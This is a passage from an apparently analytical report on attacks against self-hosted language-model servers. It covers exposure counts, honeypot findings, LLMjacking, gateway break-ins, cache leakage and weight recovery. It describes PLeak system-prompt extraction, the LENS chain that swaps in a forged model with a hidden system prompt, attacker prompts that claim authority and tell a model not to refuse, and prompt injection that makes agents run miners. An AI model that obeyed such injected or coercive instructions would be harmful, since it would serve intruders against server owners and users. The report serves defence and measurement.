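3. A small trusted program, the monitor, runs in a separate virtual machine. It decrypts the tokens just before they go to the graphics card and records who owns each stretch of the card's memory.
4. Before each operation on the card, the monitor checks a prepared rule that describes which inputs affect which outputs. It refuses any operation that would mix two users' data.
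5. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key before vLLM receives it.

The rules keep the overhead low. Many operations process a table in which each row belongs to one user, so the monitor can assign each output row the same owner as the matching input row instead of tracking every number. In tests on A800 cards, GIFT reduced vLLM's request throughput by at most 4.1%. A stronger version uses special hardware to also protect the data from the operating system and the machine's administrator. It reduced throughput by up to 6.7%, or 10.7% when a small model drafted tokens for the large one to check.

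Operators might lose other features too. GIFT adds a random number to each token before encrypting it, so identical tokens look different. vLLM could then no longer match prompts that begin the same way, which prefix caching requires, and Shi and colleagues do not list prefix caching among the features they tested. Functions that read the model's output, such as tool-call parsers, would also have to move out of the untrusted program. Developers still write part of each rule by hand, and an unusual model might need rules beyond the existing library, which covers 29 families of operations.

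Most organisations with a shared internal server would benefit more from installing updates than from GIFT, because the demonstration depended on a flaw that vLLM's developers had already fixed. GIFT is more useful to a service whose customers distrust each other, since it would also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws.

### Leftover graphics memory and mixture-of-experts models

A graphics card's memory can still hold a program's data after the program has released that memory. If the memory is not cleared before another program receives it, that program may be able to read the old data. An attacker would have to run their own code on the same card, which a chat request does not normally allow. Such an attack is most likely on a laboratory machine with several accounts or a rented card that several customers share.

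Old cache blocks could be worth reading even though they contain numbers instead of words, because an attacker may be able to convert them back into the original prompt. *From Models to Services* describes a defence, KV-Cloak, that scrambles the cache to prevent this. GIFT protects leftover data by refusing to read any memory without a recorded owner and deleting that record when the server releases the memory. Shi and colleagues did not measure how much text an attacker could recover without this protection, and Song and colleagues left such attacks out of their study. The danger is plausible, but these experiments do not show how large it is. On a laptop, malware could recover old conversations this way, as it could from the prompts that Ibrahim and colleagues found in main memory.

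Mixture-of-experts models create another possible link between users. These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. In one design, expert-choice routing, each expert picks a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can push out another's and change the other user's answer. Sun and Xiao cite 2024 work by Yona and colleagues in which an attacker used this effect to read a victim's prompt.

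That attacker needed full knowledge of the model and control over the batch containing the victim's request. Anyone can get full knowledge of a public model, but ordinary users cannot choose who shares their batch. Many popular open models also let each token choose its experts, which avoids this competition. Prefix-cache timing is a more practical threat to such models. Sun and Xiao tested their attack on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, and scored at least 0.948 at up to half of capacity.

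### Copying a model through its answers

The system prompt is usually the easiest thing to copy, and it may contain a company's working methods or the instructions behind a product. *PLeak* (2024) describes an automated way to extract it. The attacker first collects other system prompts and tries them on their own model to find questions that make the model repeat its instructions. The attacker words the questions so that the answer comes back in an altered form, which a filter looking for the original text will miss. The attacker then sends several of these questions to the target, reverses the alteration and keeps the text that the answers share.

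Separate caches do not prevent this kind of leak, because the model itself outputs the text, and an output filter would not stop a timing attack on the cache. Operators should therefore keep passwords and other secrets out of system prompts.

Copying the model's weights is much harder, though part of the last layer can leak if the server returns the scores of all possible next tokens. This layer multiplies a list of h numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to produce one score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

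s = W × x.

V is far larger than h, so the scores cannot vary freely. After collecting enough lists of scores, an attacker can calculate how many independent directions they contain, and that number is h. In Llama 3.1 8B, h is 4,096 and V is about 128,000, so a little over 4,096 complete lists would be enough. The attacker can also work out W, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates G, because

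W × x = (W × G) × (G⁻¹ × x).

In this model, W contains about 525 million of the 8 billion weights. The earlier layers are not linear, so the same calculation does not reveal them. Servers also often return only the few highest scores, so the attacker has to send many more requests. For a fine-tuned model the result may be worthless, since developers often leave the last layer unchanged from the public original.

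A more practical approach is to imitate the model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. A server producing 1,000 tokens a second could generate 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each in about seven hours. The copy would learn how the original behaves on similar questions, but it would not have the same weights and could behave differently on other questions. An operator might notice such heavy use, and a limit for each user would slow the attacker down.

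Most private servers hold nothing that would justify this effort:

| What the server holds | Value of a copy | Easier way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| A public open-weight model | None | Download it from the publisher |
| A public model with a private system prompt | Depends on the prompt | Ask Ollama for the model's details, if the owner stored the prompt there |
| A model fine-tuned on private records | Possibly high | Use Ollama's push function, or copy the files after breaking in |

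Like Bleeding Llama, the easier ways of taking a private prompt or model depend on access that a well-configured server does not give to ordinary users. Trying to extract them by questioning the model makes sense mainly for an attacker who can use only the chat endpoint. That attacker may also want the private records used to fine-tune the model more than the model itself. A fine-tuned model can repeat details from those records, so the operator should give access only to people who are allowed to see them.

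## Internet scans: how many private servers strangers can reach

Spying on other users and copying a model both require access to the server's endpoints. A private server should give that access only to its owner, but many accept requests from anyone who finds their address. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, and a program that tries one port on a million addresses a second covers them all in about 72 minutes. Most people don't need to run such a program, because Shodan, Censys and FOFA scan the internet continuously and let users search the results.

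Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to more than 300,000. They differ mainly because researchers counted over different periods and required different amounts of proof before counting a server.

### What each check proves

A researcher can test a suspected model server in four steps:

1. Connect to the port. Ollama normally uses port 11434. If the connection succeeds, some program is listening there, but it may not be a model server.
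2. Read the front page. Ollama's contains the words "Ollama is running". vLLM returns only a general "Not Found" message, which many other programs also use, so *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) describes an extra search for the name "vLLM".
3. Request the list of models. According to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), a correctly formatted list shows that the interface is open, even if the list is empty. A proxy may still block other functions. The list can also show a thief what is there: LeakIX found servers with more than 30 models, and some with privately fine-tuned ones.
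4. Send a prompt. A real answer shows that a stranger can use the owner's hardware, but the test itself uses somebody else's computer without permission.

Decoy servers can pass all four checks. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot that returns a believable model list, repeats a phrase on request and solves simple sums, all without running a model. A question that needs reasoning would expose it. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) accept the same weakness in the honeypot they describe in *InferD*, which answers from prepared text.

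### Counts over months and counts on one day

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys from January 2026, reports 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Most were not online for the whole period. The scanners saw 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and together produced nearly 76% of all observations. About 5,000 capable hosts were online 87% of the time on average.

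A count over many months can therefore be much larger than the number of servers reachable on any one day. If N servers are reachable at a time and each keeps its address for τ days on average, a scanner that watches for T days will see about

N × (1 + T/τ)

different addresses. Elzer and colleagues cite a Shodan search that showed nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers. With N = 20,000 and an average stay of 38 days, the total after 293 days would be about 174,000, close to SentinelLABS's figure. Elzer and colleagues also cite a study by Xu and colleagues that observed 152,137 Ollama servers in 362 days, which would fit an average stay of 55 days. The true lengths of stay are unknown, but these are plausible for a mix of brief tests and permanent servers. Home connections may inflate the total further, because internet providers often change their customers' addresses and one computer can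 then count several times.

More than 48% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study advertised tool calling, and SentinelLABS considers exposed servers with tools the most severe risk it found. The figure doesn't show how many of those hosts could carry out an action for a stranger. Ollama reports whether a model can write tool calls, not whether any software will run them, so a stranger who connects directly gets the call back as text. SentinelLABS also warns that strangers could ask for internal documents, but the application that searches those documents usually sits in front of Ollama, so the stranger would have to reach that application as well.

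### Why the other counts differ

The smallest count comes from Cisco Talos researchers, who used Shodan to find just over 1,100 servers in about ten minutes, according to Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025). This shows how easy the search is, but such a short search gives a poor estimate of the total. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports that a Shodan count from April 2026 found more than 25,000 Ollama servers, and that the researcher confirmed the danger by deleting a model from one of them. The deletion proves access to a management endpoint, but scans should avoid causing this kind of damage.

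The largest estimate is Cyera's, which ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeats in a warning about Bleeding Llama. This estimate is far above the one-day counts and closer to the number of Ollama records that FOFA returns for a period of almost a year, so it probably overstates how many servers an attacker could have reached on the day of the warning.

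| Count | What it covers | Date | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,100 | Ollama, ten-minute search | September 2025 | A match in Shodan |
| 175,108 | Ollama, over 293 days | Published January 2026 | Seen in at least one scan |
| About 12,000 | Ollama | February 2026 | Open without a login |
| Over 25,000 | Ollama | April 2026 | A match in Shodan |
| Over 300,000 | Ollama, Cyera's estimate | May 2026 | Reachable from the internet |
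| 36,769 | AI services, counted by Mysterium VPN | September 2026 | Reachable from the internet |
| 7,675 | Ollama, counted by Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | A readable model list |

Some counts include much more than model servers. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers with exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. But 113,926 of them ran n8n, a program that automates tasks by connecting other services. The growth is evidence that people are putting more AI software online, but it does not show that the number of exposed model servers grew at the same rate.

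Mysterium VPN's count also covers AI services more broadly. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of them had an HTTP authentication gate, which means the web server itself requires a login. Some of the other 98% may still be protected, because many web interfaces load a normal page and then ask for a password on it, which a test for an HTTP gate could miss.

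Scans find far fewer servers when they count only those that answer a prompt. The security company Intruder found that roughly 1,600 of about 5,200 servers (31%) answered one. Some of the rest may have had no model installed or too little memory to load one. A stranger cannot generate text on such a server right then, but its management endpoints may still be open, which would let the stranger install a model small enough to run.

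### Testing whether a weakness is real

The two largest academic studies both used FOFA but got very different results. In April 2025, Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services belonging to 15 products, including 155,423 Ollama servers. In a sample of 384 Ollama servers, 75% responded to requests for their models, 57% to requests to generate text and 28% to requests to delete a model. Overall, 80% responded to at least one request.

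Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) objected in *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services* that a response does not prove that a function works. A server can report success with the status code 200 and still return an error message, a blank reply or an ordinary web page. Their program, LENS, checks the content of the reply as well as the status code, and generally counts an endpoint as exploitable only if the endpoint returns meaningful data without signs of an error.

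In August 2025, FOFA listed 384,588 Ollama entries from roughly the previous year, and the team downloaded 9,999 of them, the most that FOFA allows:

| Stage | Ollama servers left |
|---|---|
| Entries downloaded from FOFA | 9,999 |
| Still online | 1,959 |
| Different addresses | 1,811 |
| At least one endpoint available | 430 |
| At least one endpoint exploitable | 421 |

Four out of five entries were already dead. If the downloaded entries were typical of the whole list, the number of exploitable servers would be

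384,588 × 421 / 9,999 ≈ 16,200.

This figure is rough because FOFA may not have returned a random selection. But it falls between LeakIX's 12,000 and Shodan's 25,000, so there were probably tens of thousands of usable Ollama servers, or slightly fewer, at any one time during 2025 and early 2026.

Chance cannot explain the gap between the two studies. The sample size needed to estimate a percentage to within five points, with 95% confidence, is

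1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384,

which is the size that Hou and colleagues chose. Yet they found that 80% of sampled servers responded, while LENS found that 23% of live ones were exploitable. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to their stricter test, their larger sample and FOFA's own rules for recognising products. Four months also passed between the studies, and some owners may have closed their servers.

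Counts of less common software depend even more on how a scan identifies the product. Hou and colleagues counted 28,445 servers running Jan, a chat program, and 6,077 running vLLM, but the LENS team found only 8 running Jan and 34 running vLLM. Hou and colleagues searched for product names in page titles, and "Jan" could also match pages about January. They also found 6,206 services under one domain name that shared only two addresses. They interpret this as repeated use of the same installation package, but it means that thousands of entries can represent very few machines. The vLLM figures are therefore too uncertain to show how many vLLM servers strangers could reach.

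LENS also tests whether an attacker could combine several endpoints. On Ollama, the attack replaces a model with a forged one:

1. The attacker reads the list of models.
2. They copy the chosen model under another name and delete the original.
3. They create a model with the original name and a hidden system prompt.
4. The owner uses it as before and receives misleading answers.

Liu and colleagues report that 417 of the 430 Ollama servers with an available endpoint (97%) allowed the complete chain. Those 417 made up 23% of all live servers and 4% of the entries the team downloaded. The team demonstrated the full effect on servers that volunteers set up for the study, where a forged Llama model produced advice to use an outdated form of Wi-Fi encryption and turn off the router's firewall.

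The word "exploitable" also needs caution for other products, because LENS counts a documentation page, or even a sign-in page, as exploitable if it loads. By that measure, 71% of live servers running Open WebUI, a web interface often used with Ollama, were exploitable. In a stricter test, only 35 of 4,448 available servers let a stranger use the interface without logging in. Stricter testing gave clearer evidence of the danger for Dify, a tool for building applications on models. The default database password worked on 217 of the 358 servers that exposed their database port.

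### Traces of strangers

On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 read the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers. Germany had the most, with 1,306. On 4,209 servers, or 54.8%, the lists contained names that suggest outsiders had been there. A model that a stranger downloads or creates stays in the list until somebody deletes it. KIberblick gives the following numbers, and one server can have several kinds of trace:

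| Trace | Servers |
|---|---|
| Markers such as "beacon" or "verif", some including the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare numerical address | 1,817 |
| Models loaded through free tunnels or temporary registries | 1,721 |
| Names of well-known commercial models, probably small models renamed | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to sensitive files | 55 |

The markers probably come from people testing which servers accept their commands. When a server downloads a model from a tester's address, the tester learns that it accepts commands and can make outgoing connections. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the 54.8% reflects months of activity. It is also a poor guide to how many people left markers, since one person with a script could mark thousands of servers. Security researchers may have left some of the markers.

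The most worrying traces are the file paths, which pointed to password files, environment variables, settings for Amazon's cloud and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. The method resembles an attack on Probllama, an old flaw in Ollama's pull function, but the names show only what somebody tried to read. Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that Rapid7's read-only investigation did not establish whether any attempt succeeded. An updated server could carry the same name after a failed attack, and so could a honeypot. Rapid7 warned that exposure counts should leave out likely decoys.

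At least one cloud model appeared on 79% of the lists. A stranger could use these models at the owner's expense only if the server were signed in to an Ollama account, and the presence of a cloud model on the list does not prove that it was. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many accounts were open to abuse. It found no case of a stranger using one.

The lists can also understate misuse, because an intruder can delete a model before leaving, and sending prompts adds nothing to the list. Rapid7 advises owners who find a model name they cannot explain to treat the server as compromised. Deleting the model is not enough, because the intruder may also have read keys or changed other files.

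### How owners expose a server by accident

The simplest mistake is to set OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0 on a machine with a public address. Docker, a program that runs software in containers, can also expose the server, even if the owner never changes that setting. A container has its own loopback address, which the host cannot reach, so Docker has to forward a port on the host to the program inside. Ollama's Docker example uses the setting 11434:11434, which by default accepts connections from other machines as well as the host.

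A firewall on the host may not block outside connections. Many Linux users rely on ufw, a tool that can refuse incoming connections to chosen ports. But Docker redirects traffic for a published port to the container before it reaches the rules that ufw applies to the host's own programs. An owner who runs the server in Docker can therefore block port 11434 in ufw, see the rule listed as active and still have a server that anyone can use.

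Writing Docker's port setting as 127.0.0.1:11434:11434 restricts the port to the host. KIberblick adds that in Docker versions before 28.0.0, machines on the same local network segment could still reach the port, so owners should update Docker too. A cloud provider's firewall also helps because it filters traffic before it reaches the machine.

Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that such exposure is predictable and not simply careless, because developers assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide it. The Docker example supports their view, since an owner can follow the instructions and still open the port. Hou and colleagues blame documentation that covers quick setup but gives little information about the risks. Technical knowledge offers limited protection. The LENS team's volunteers all had at least a master's degree in a field related to computer science, yet after they followed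 online tutorials and put their servers online for remote use, strangers could use 11 of the 13 Ollama endpoints.

According to Hammouchi and Lenzini, scanners index exposed AI services within hours, so even a server that someone opens to the internet for an afternoon's test may be in a search engine's records by the evening.

### What scans miss

IPv6, the newer addressing system, has too many addresses to scan them all. A single home network usually has 2⁶⁴, and trying each one at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years, so researchers have to guess which addresses are in use. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* reports one exposed Ollama server, but the study looked for devices at the edge of networks, mainly routers, which rarely run language models. Its result is therefore almost no help in estimating how many model servers are reachable over IPv6.

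Scans also miss servers on unusual ports and servers that their owners reach through a tunnel or a proxy with its own domain name. A search for port 11434 will not find the second kind, but someone who knows or guesses the domain name can connect. A server that blocks known scanners looks closed to them but is open to other visitors.

The largest gap in internet scans is servers inside organisations. A company's shared server may have no login and accept requests from every computer in the building, but an outside scan reaches only the company's firewall. This probably distorts the comparison between products. Ollama dominates the counts partly because individuals run it on machines with public addresses, while companies often run vLLM on private networks. Those vLLM servers may still be easy to reach from inside the company.

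None of these studies counts the private servers that are not exposed, so the share that is exposed can't be calculated from them. For example, 20,000 exposed servers would be 2% of the total if a million computers run Ollama, but 0.2% if ten million do. The scans also miss local-only servers that a web page could reach through the owner's browser.

Owners can judge their risk more reliably by testing their own server than from these totals. KIberblick suggests requesting the model list from another network, such as a phone's mobile connection with any VPN turned off. If a list comes back, strangers can get it too. If the request times out, the owner still needs to check IPv6, other ports, domain names and tunnels.

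## Honeypots and intrusion reports: who attacks and what they take

Scans count the servers that strangers can reach. To learn who those strangers are, researchers and security companies run honeypots, decoy servers that record whatever visitors send. Nobody has a legitimate need to use a decoy, so every visitor is at least curious and may be malicious.

Most visitors only identify the server's software and list its models. Elzer and colleagues ran their imitation of Ollama in four deployments on cloud and university networks. In 84 days it recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, mostly automated programs making these checks. A minority of visitors tried to change models, use up the server's resources, install cryptocurrency miners or make the server contact other machines. If all four deployments ran throughout, each saw an average of between 8 and 33 new addresses a day, depending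 on how many addresses reached more than one deployment.

Each address sent about 100 requests on average, so totals like these reflect repeated requests more than the number of attackers. Companies often count "sessions" instead, and a session may contain only a greeting.

### Visitors who check what answers

GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, counted 91,403 "attack sessions" on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. It reported that two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days from 28 December, about one every 12 seconds.

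The two addresses sent harmless messages to more than 73 models. The most common was "hi", which the decoys received 32,716 times. The senders also asked how many states the United States has, what the date was, which model was answering, and how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". A correct answer about the states shows that a real model is running, and some weaker models get the strawberry question wrong. The senders requested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini by name too. Ollama cannot run those models, so GreyNoise concluded that the senders were looking for badly configured proxies that would pass requests to somebody's paid account.

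GreyNoise attributes this to a professional attacker because attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws in other software had previously come from both addresses. That history is better evidence about the addresses than about the person using them, since hosting companies rent the same address to one customer after another.

GreyNoise's decoys also recorded a server-side request forgery (SSRF) campaign, in which the senders used Ollama's pull function to make a server connect to an address they controlled. If the server connected, they knew the method worked. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical fingerprint, so the senders probably shared one tool. Activity peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise thought the senders were probably security researchers or bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws, though it considered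 the campaign's scale questionable.

*Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*, by the AI agent security vendor Zenity, describes a few dozen similar requests from three addresses between 24 March and 11 April 2026. Zenity interpreted them less charitably, suspecting that the senders were preparing attacks, because reputation services had already flagged the addresses as malicious. But one address was an exit of the anonymity network Tor, which many unrelated people share, so its flag reveals little about who sent these requests. Neither company reports that anyone went beyond the test. The markers that Rapid7 found on real Ollama servers suggest that similar testing is also common outside the decoys.

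Between February and June 2026, Zenity recorded about 60,000 requests from 235 addresses that only checked whether a server was online, and about 31,000 requests for model lists from roughly 1,000 addresses. One program sent "Hi" to each of eight models exactly 2,619 times. Another sent greetings to 31 models in about 23,000 requests while trying 40 different keys. Thousands of greetings in a server's log may therefore come from only one or two senders.

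### Selling access to other people's models

Some of this testing supplies a business that resells access to models. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a report from the company Pillar Security, describes 35,000 sessions that the company's decoys recorded over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. It traces part of this traffic to a website that sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. The site advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

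Cohen and Fogel describe a division of labour in which bots and public search engines such as Shodan find open servers, a computer linked to the website tests them, and the website then sells the access. The testing happens two to eight hours after a server appears in public scans. The computer tries placeholder keys, lists the models and checks the quality of the answers.

The link between the testing and the website is fairly strong. The testing computer's address is in the same small block as the website's servers. It is also one of GreyNoise's two busy addresses, the source of 30,514 sessions, so two companies with separate decoys recorded the same tester. The greeting on the site's administration page uses the name "Hecker", an alias that Cohen and Fogel connect to another online service through shared technical records. This identifies an online persona but not a legal name.

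The link to the scanners is weaker because, as Cohen and Fogel acknowledge, the delay of two to eight hours would also fit a reseller who reads Shodan's results. They do not describe tracing any sale to a particular hijacked server, so it is unclear how much of the merchandise comes from private servers and how much from stolen keys. The 35,000 sessions also overstate the resale business, because by late January 60% of the traffic came from an apparently separate campaign looking for MCP servers, which connect models to tools.

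LLMjacking began with stolen cloud accounts and later spread to private servers. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) recounts that the cloud security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024 for the use of stolen credentials to run paid models. Sysdig calculated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. By 2025, resellers were trading billions of stolen tokens.

The output of a private server is worth much less. If it generates r tokens a second and a paid service charges q dollars per million tokens, a full day's output is worth

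86,400 × r × q / 1,000,000 dollars.

At an illustrative price of $0.50 per million tokens, a home computer generating 50 tokens a second produces $2.16 worth of text a day. A larger server generating 1,000 tokens a second produces about $43 worth, which a reseller offering a 40 to 60% discount could sell for $17 to $26. Sysdig's worst case equals the value of a day's output from about 21,000 such home computers, roughly the number of Ollama servers that Shodan finds exposed at one time.

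This helps explain why testers request GPT-4o from an Ollama server. A proxy connected to a paid account can be worth far more than the graphics card in the same machine. The owner of an exposed home server loses mostly electricity and waiting time, unless the server is signed in to a paid cloud service.

### People who want a free model for their own tools

Thieves may also want the computing power for themselves. Clark points out that an open private server has no quota or bill and does not link requests to a paying customer. That suits people whose tools call a model hundreds of times, particularly if a commercial provider might close their account because of their requests.

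Such people enter the open server's address in their own program in place of a paid service's address, and the server answers because its owner has left it open. They do not need a software flaw, so installing updates would not keep them out, but closing the port or requiring a proper login would. Attackers also try the sample key from the documentation, so that key does not protect the server. The LiteLLM gateway listens on every network interface by default and accepts any key if the operator has not set one.

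Zenity reports three operators who used its decoys in this way between March and May 2026:

- One connected a program with 150 tools for attacking networks, websites and cloud systems. The operator had first listed the server's models, but did not give the program a target.
- Another connected a coding assistant with instructions for reverse-engineering websites. The instructions claimed full legal authority and told the model not to refuse. The operator's 18 requests contained only test messages such as "hello".
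- A third ran an automated tool for breaking into websites and directed it at a real French auction site. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was steering it. Zenity says that it blocked the attempt in time.

Zenity could read these plans because a model server does not normally keep earlier requests. The client has to send its instructions, tools and conversation again each time, so the owner of a decoy receives a complete copy.

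It also makes such tools a heavy load on the server. The prompt aimed at the auction site had 140,000 characters, or about 35,000 tokens at four characters each. The earlier example model, which needs 128 KiB of cache per token, would use 4.6 GB to hold it. The instructions called for at least 2,000 steps. Sending the prompt once per step would total 70 million tokens, worth $35 at the illustrative price, although a server with a prefix cache would avoid most of the repeated work.

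The attack tools run on the attacker's computer, so traffic to the targeted website would come from the attacker's address or a proxy's. The model server supplies only the text that guides the attack, and the website's operator would not see that it was involved.

The three operators seem to be different people. The coding assistant's requests contained the name of a GitHub account, which Zenity thinks is probably the operator's. Nothing similar identifies the other two. Reputation services had not flagged any of the three addresses, and Zenity took this as a reason to examine them more closely. In the SSRF campaign, however, it had treated flags as a sign of malice. If both the presence and the absence of flags count as suspicious, flags are weak evidence of malice.

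Clark describes a more determined user, who ran a self-written attack tool on an open Ollama server that Sysdig was monitoring. Sysdig captured one session of about eight and a half hours on 12 June 2026 and three more on 14 June, totalling about six and a half hours. The tool used the model to identify a target's software, match it to known flaws, write attacks and decide what to do next. Most often, well over a hundred times, it used the model to pick passwords and other secrets out of files.

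The tool was still under development. Its developer added tasks and rewrote others during the first day, and the next sessions started with the improved set. Every target was on a private network. The targets included two invented practice applications and addresses of the kind a well-known training laboratory uses. The tool also requested three commercial models that Ollama does not offer, which suggests that its developer had replaced a paid service with the open server.

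The same tool and practice targets appeared in all four sessions, and each came from a home internet connection in India. This is good evidence of a single developer or team, but it does not identify them. Clark says their purpose is unclear and may be legitimate, although using the server without permission would still be illegal. The prompts describe the work as authorised, which Clark reads as a way to make the model comply. That claim is weak evidence either way, since an honest tester and a criminal would both make it.

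### Intruders who want the machine and its keys

Other visitors try to take over the model server as they would any other computer. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, recorded attempts to install a cryptocurrency miner and a backdoor through Ollama's create function. In one request, the sender asked the model to download and run an installer. Another request contained a command in the template of a new model.

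Akamai does not report that either attempt succeeded on a real server. A model without tools can only write text about running an installer, and Akamai does not identify a flaw that would make Ollama execute the template. The sender may have misunderstood the software or hoped to find a server with an unusual configuration.

The malware was built with much more care than the method of delivery. It disguised itself as part of the operating system, limited the miner to half of the processor's capacity and checked every 15 minutes that it was still running. It communicated through a network of infected machines, so defenders could not disable it by blocking one address. The miner produces Monero, a currency that people mine on ordinary processors, so the attacker had no particular use for the graphics card and could have used almost any unprotected server.

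Gateways are worth more because they hold keys to many paid services. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a real LiteLLM gateway and concluded with high confidence that the intruder got in through the gateway's own exposed interface. The likely route combined a flaw in the function that tests connections to tools with another that weakens the login check. Microsoft describes the intruder's actions in this order:

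1. The intruder copied passwords and keys from the gateway's environment variables, including the address and password of its database.
2. They downloaded further programs and gave them names that resembled normal system services.
3. They looked for other criminals' miners, removed them and prepared the machine for their own.
4. They used the stolen password to copy more keys from the database, including those that the gateway had issued to its users.
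5. They added their own login key so that they could return.

The database theft shows that the intruder, or whoever wrote the tools, knew how LiteLLM stores its data. An owner who only removed the miner would have left the thief with working keys.

Microsoft describes two related cases. In RAGFlow, a program for answering questions about documents, an intruder changed the code so that it copied every model provider key the owner entered afterwards. The intruder installed no miner, which could have attracted attention. The altered program would have copied replacement keys too, so the owner would have to rebuild it before entering them. In Kestra, which automates workflows, the intruder collected secrets from neighbouring containers and installed a miner. Microsoft is confident about which flaw allowed the Kestra break-in, but has low confidence about which flaw, if any, let the RAGFlow intruder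 run code.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports similar behaviour on decoys. Attackers used the same LiteLLM connection test to start miners and made the test appear to succeed. Some took the gateway's master key from the running program's memory. Others tried the sample key and asked the model to name itself. Wiz suggests the answer helps them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model or leave.

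Wiz also saw prompts that tried to make AI agents run a command. Successful sessions on one type of decoy ended with a cryptocurrency miner, so attackers were using prompt injection to make money. Outside researchers have linked Qilin, a ransomware group, to attacks that combine the two LiteLLM flaws. Wiz reports this link but offers no evidence of its own. If it is correct, extortion is another of the attackers' motives.

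Some break-ins at gateways may have little to do with AI. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) describes a LiteLLM server, connected to Amazon's model service, that the security company Darktrace detected mining cryptocurrency on 12 June. Malone, a specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), called it "a cloud intrusion pattern we've been watching since at least 2018", in which remote login is open to the internet and attackers guess passwords. Malone's reading is plausible for that case, because someone mining cryptocurrency does not need to know what a server is for. It fits the Microsoft case less well, since that intruder searched LiteLLM's database tables. Malone agrees that the gateway's keys make even a routine break-in more damaging.

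Botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control, can automate the search for such machines. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes one that began spreading widely in early July 2026. NadMesh uses Shodan to find servers running Ollama or one of six other AI programs, and puts them ahead of randomly chosen addresses in its queue. It then checks for more than 20 ways in, including unprotected databases, container systems and MCP servers. It collects cloud keys, cluster access tokens, and lists of models and tools from the machines it captures.

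NadMesh may not break into machines through Ollama. Datadog's *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026) describes tests of a recent version of the program in an isolated laboratory. It requested Ollama's model list and tried its text generation, but Datadog saw no attempt to exploit Ollama. When Datadog gave it an imitation MCP tool for running commands, it called the tool and reported the result to its controller. An exposed Ollama server may therefore interest the operator partly as a sign that somebody set up the machine quickly and left other services open.

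The NadMesh botnet spreads without much human help. When Datadog blocked its connections and gave it no instructions, it still tried to reach 742 addresses in two minutes. According to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026), the operator's dashboard showed a count of 3,811 different Amazon cloud keys. Some could be expired or come from decoys, and the operator's own count is not a reliable measure of success. XLab infers a commercial motive from the dashboard, which tracks how many targets pass each stage of the attack. Researchers have identified the control servers but not who runs them.

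### An attack within hours of an advisory

Intruders can exploit a software flaw before many operators have read about it. The clearest case is a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in the model server LMDeploy (CVE-2026-33626), which The Hacker News (2026) gives a severity score of 7.5. LMDeploy's image loader fetched any web address in a chat request, including internal ones.

LMDeploy's developers published the advisory on their project's page on 18 April 2026, and GitHub listed it in its main database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that somebody tried the flaw on one of its decoys at 03:35 the next morning. That was 12 hours and 31 minutes after the database listing and about three and a half days after the developers published the advisory. Sysdig counts from the listing because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search.

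Sysdig found no published attack code at the time, but the advisory named the vulnerable function and explained which check was missing. A competent programmer or a language model could have written an attack from that description.

The intruder sent ten requests in just over eight minutes. They used the first to try to get access keys from Amazon's metadata service and the next to check for Redis, a database that often runs beside other programs. They then tested whether the server could contact an outside address, read its list of endpoints and tried a management function that disconnects machines in a cluster. Finally, they checked three more ports on the decoy, including the usual one for the MySQL database.

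The target was a decoy, so no real server is known to have lost data in this session. The choice of addresses shows that the intruder wanted credentials and a way into the internal network, not the model's answers. Sysdig describes the last three checks as a scripted sweep, but they came 19 and 17 seconds apart, which is slow for a script and would also fit a person typing. The requests came from one IP address in Hong Kong, which the intruder may have rented or used as a proxy.

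LMDeploy's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.12.3. Operators on Amazon's cloud can also require the newer form of the metadata service. Clients then need a token, which they must first obtain with a kind of request that the image loader cannot send. This protection would work even if the attack came before the update.

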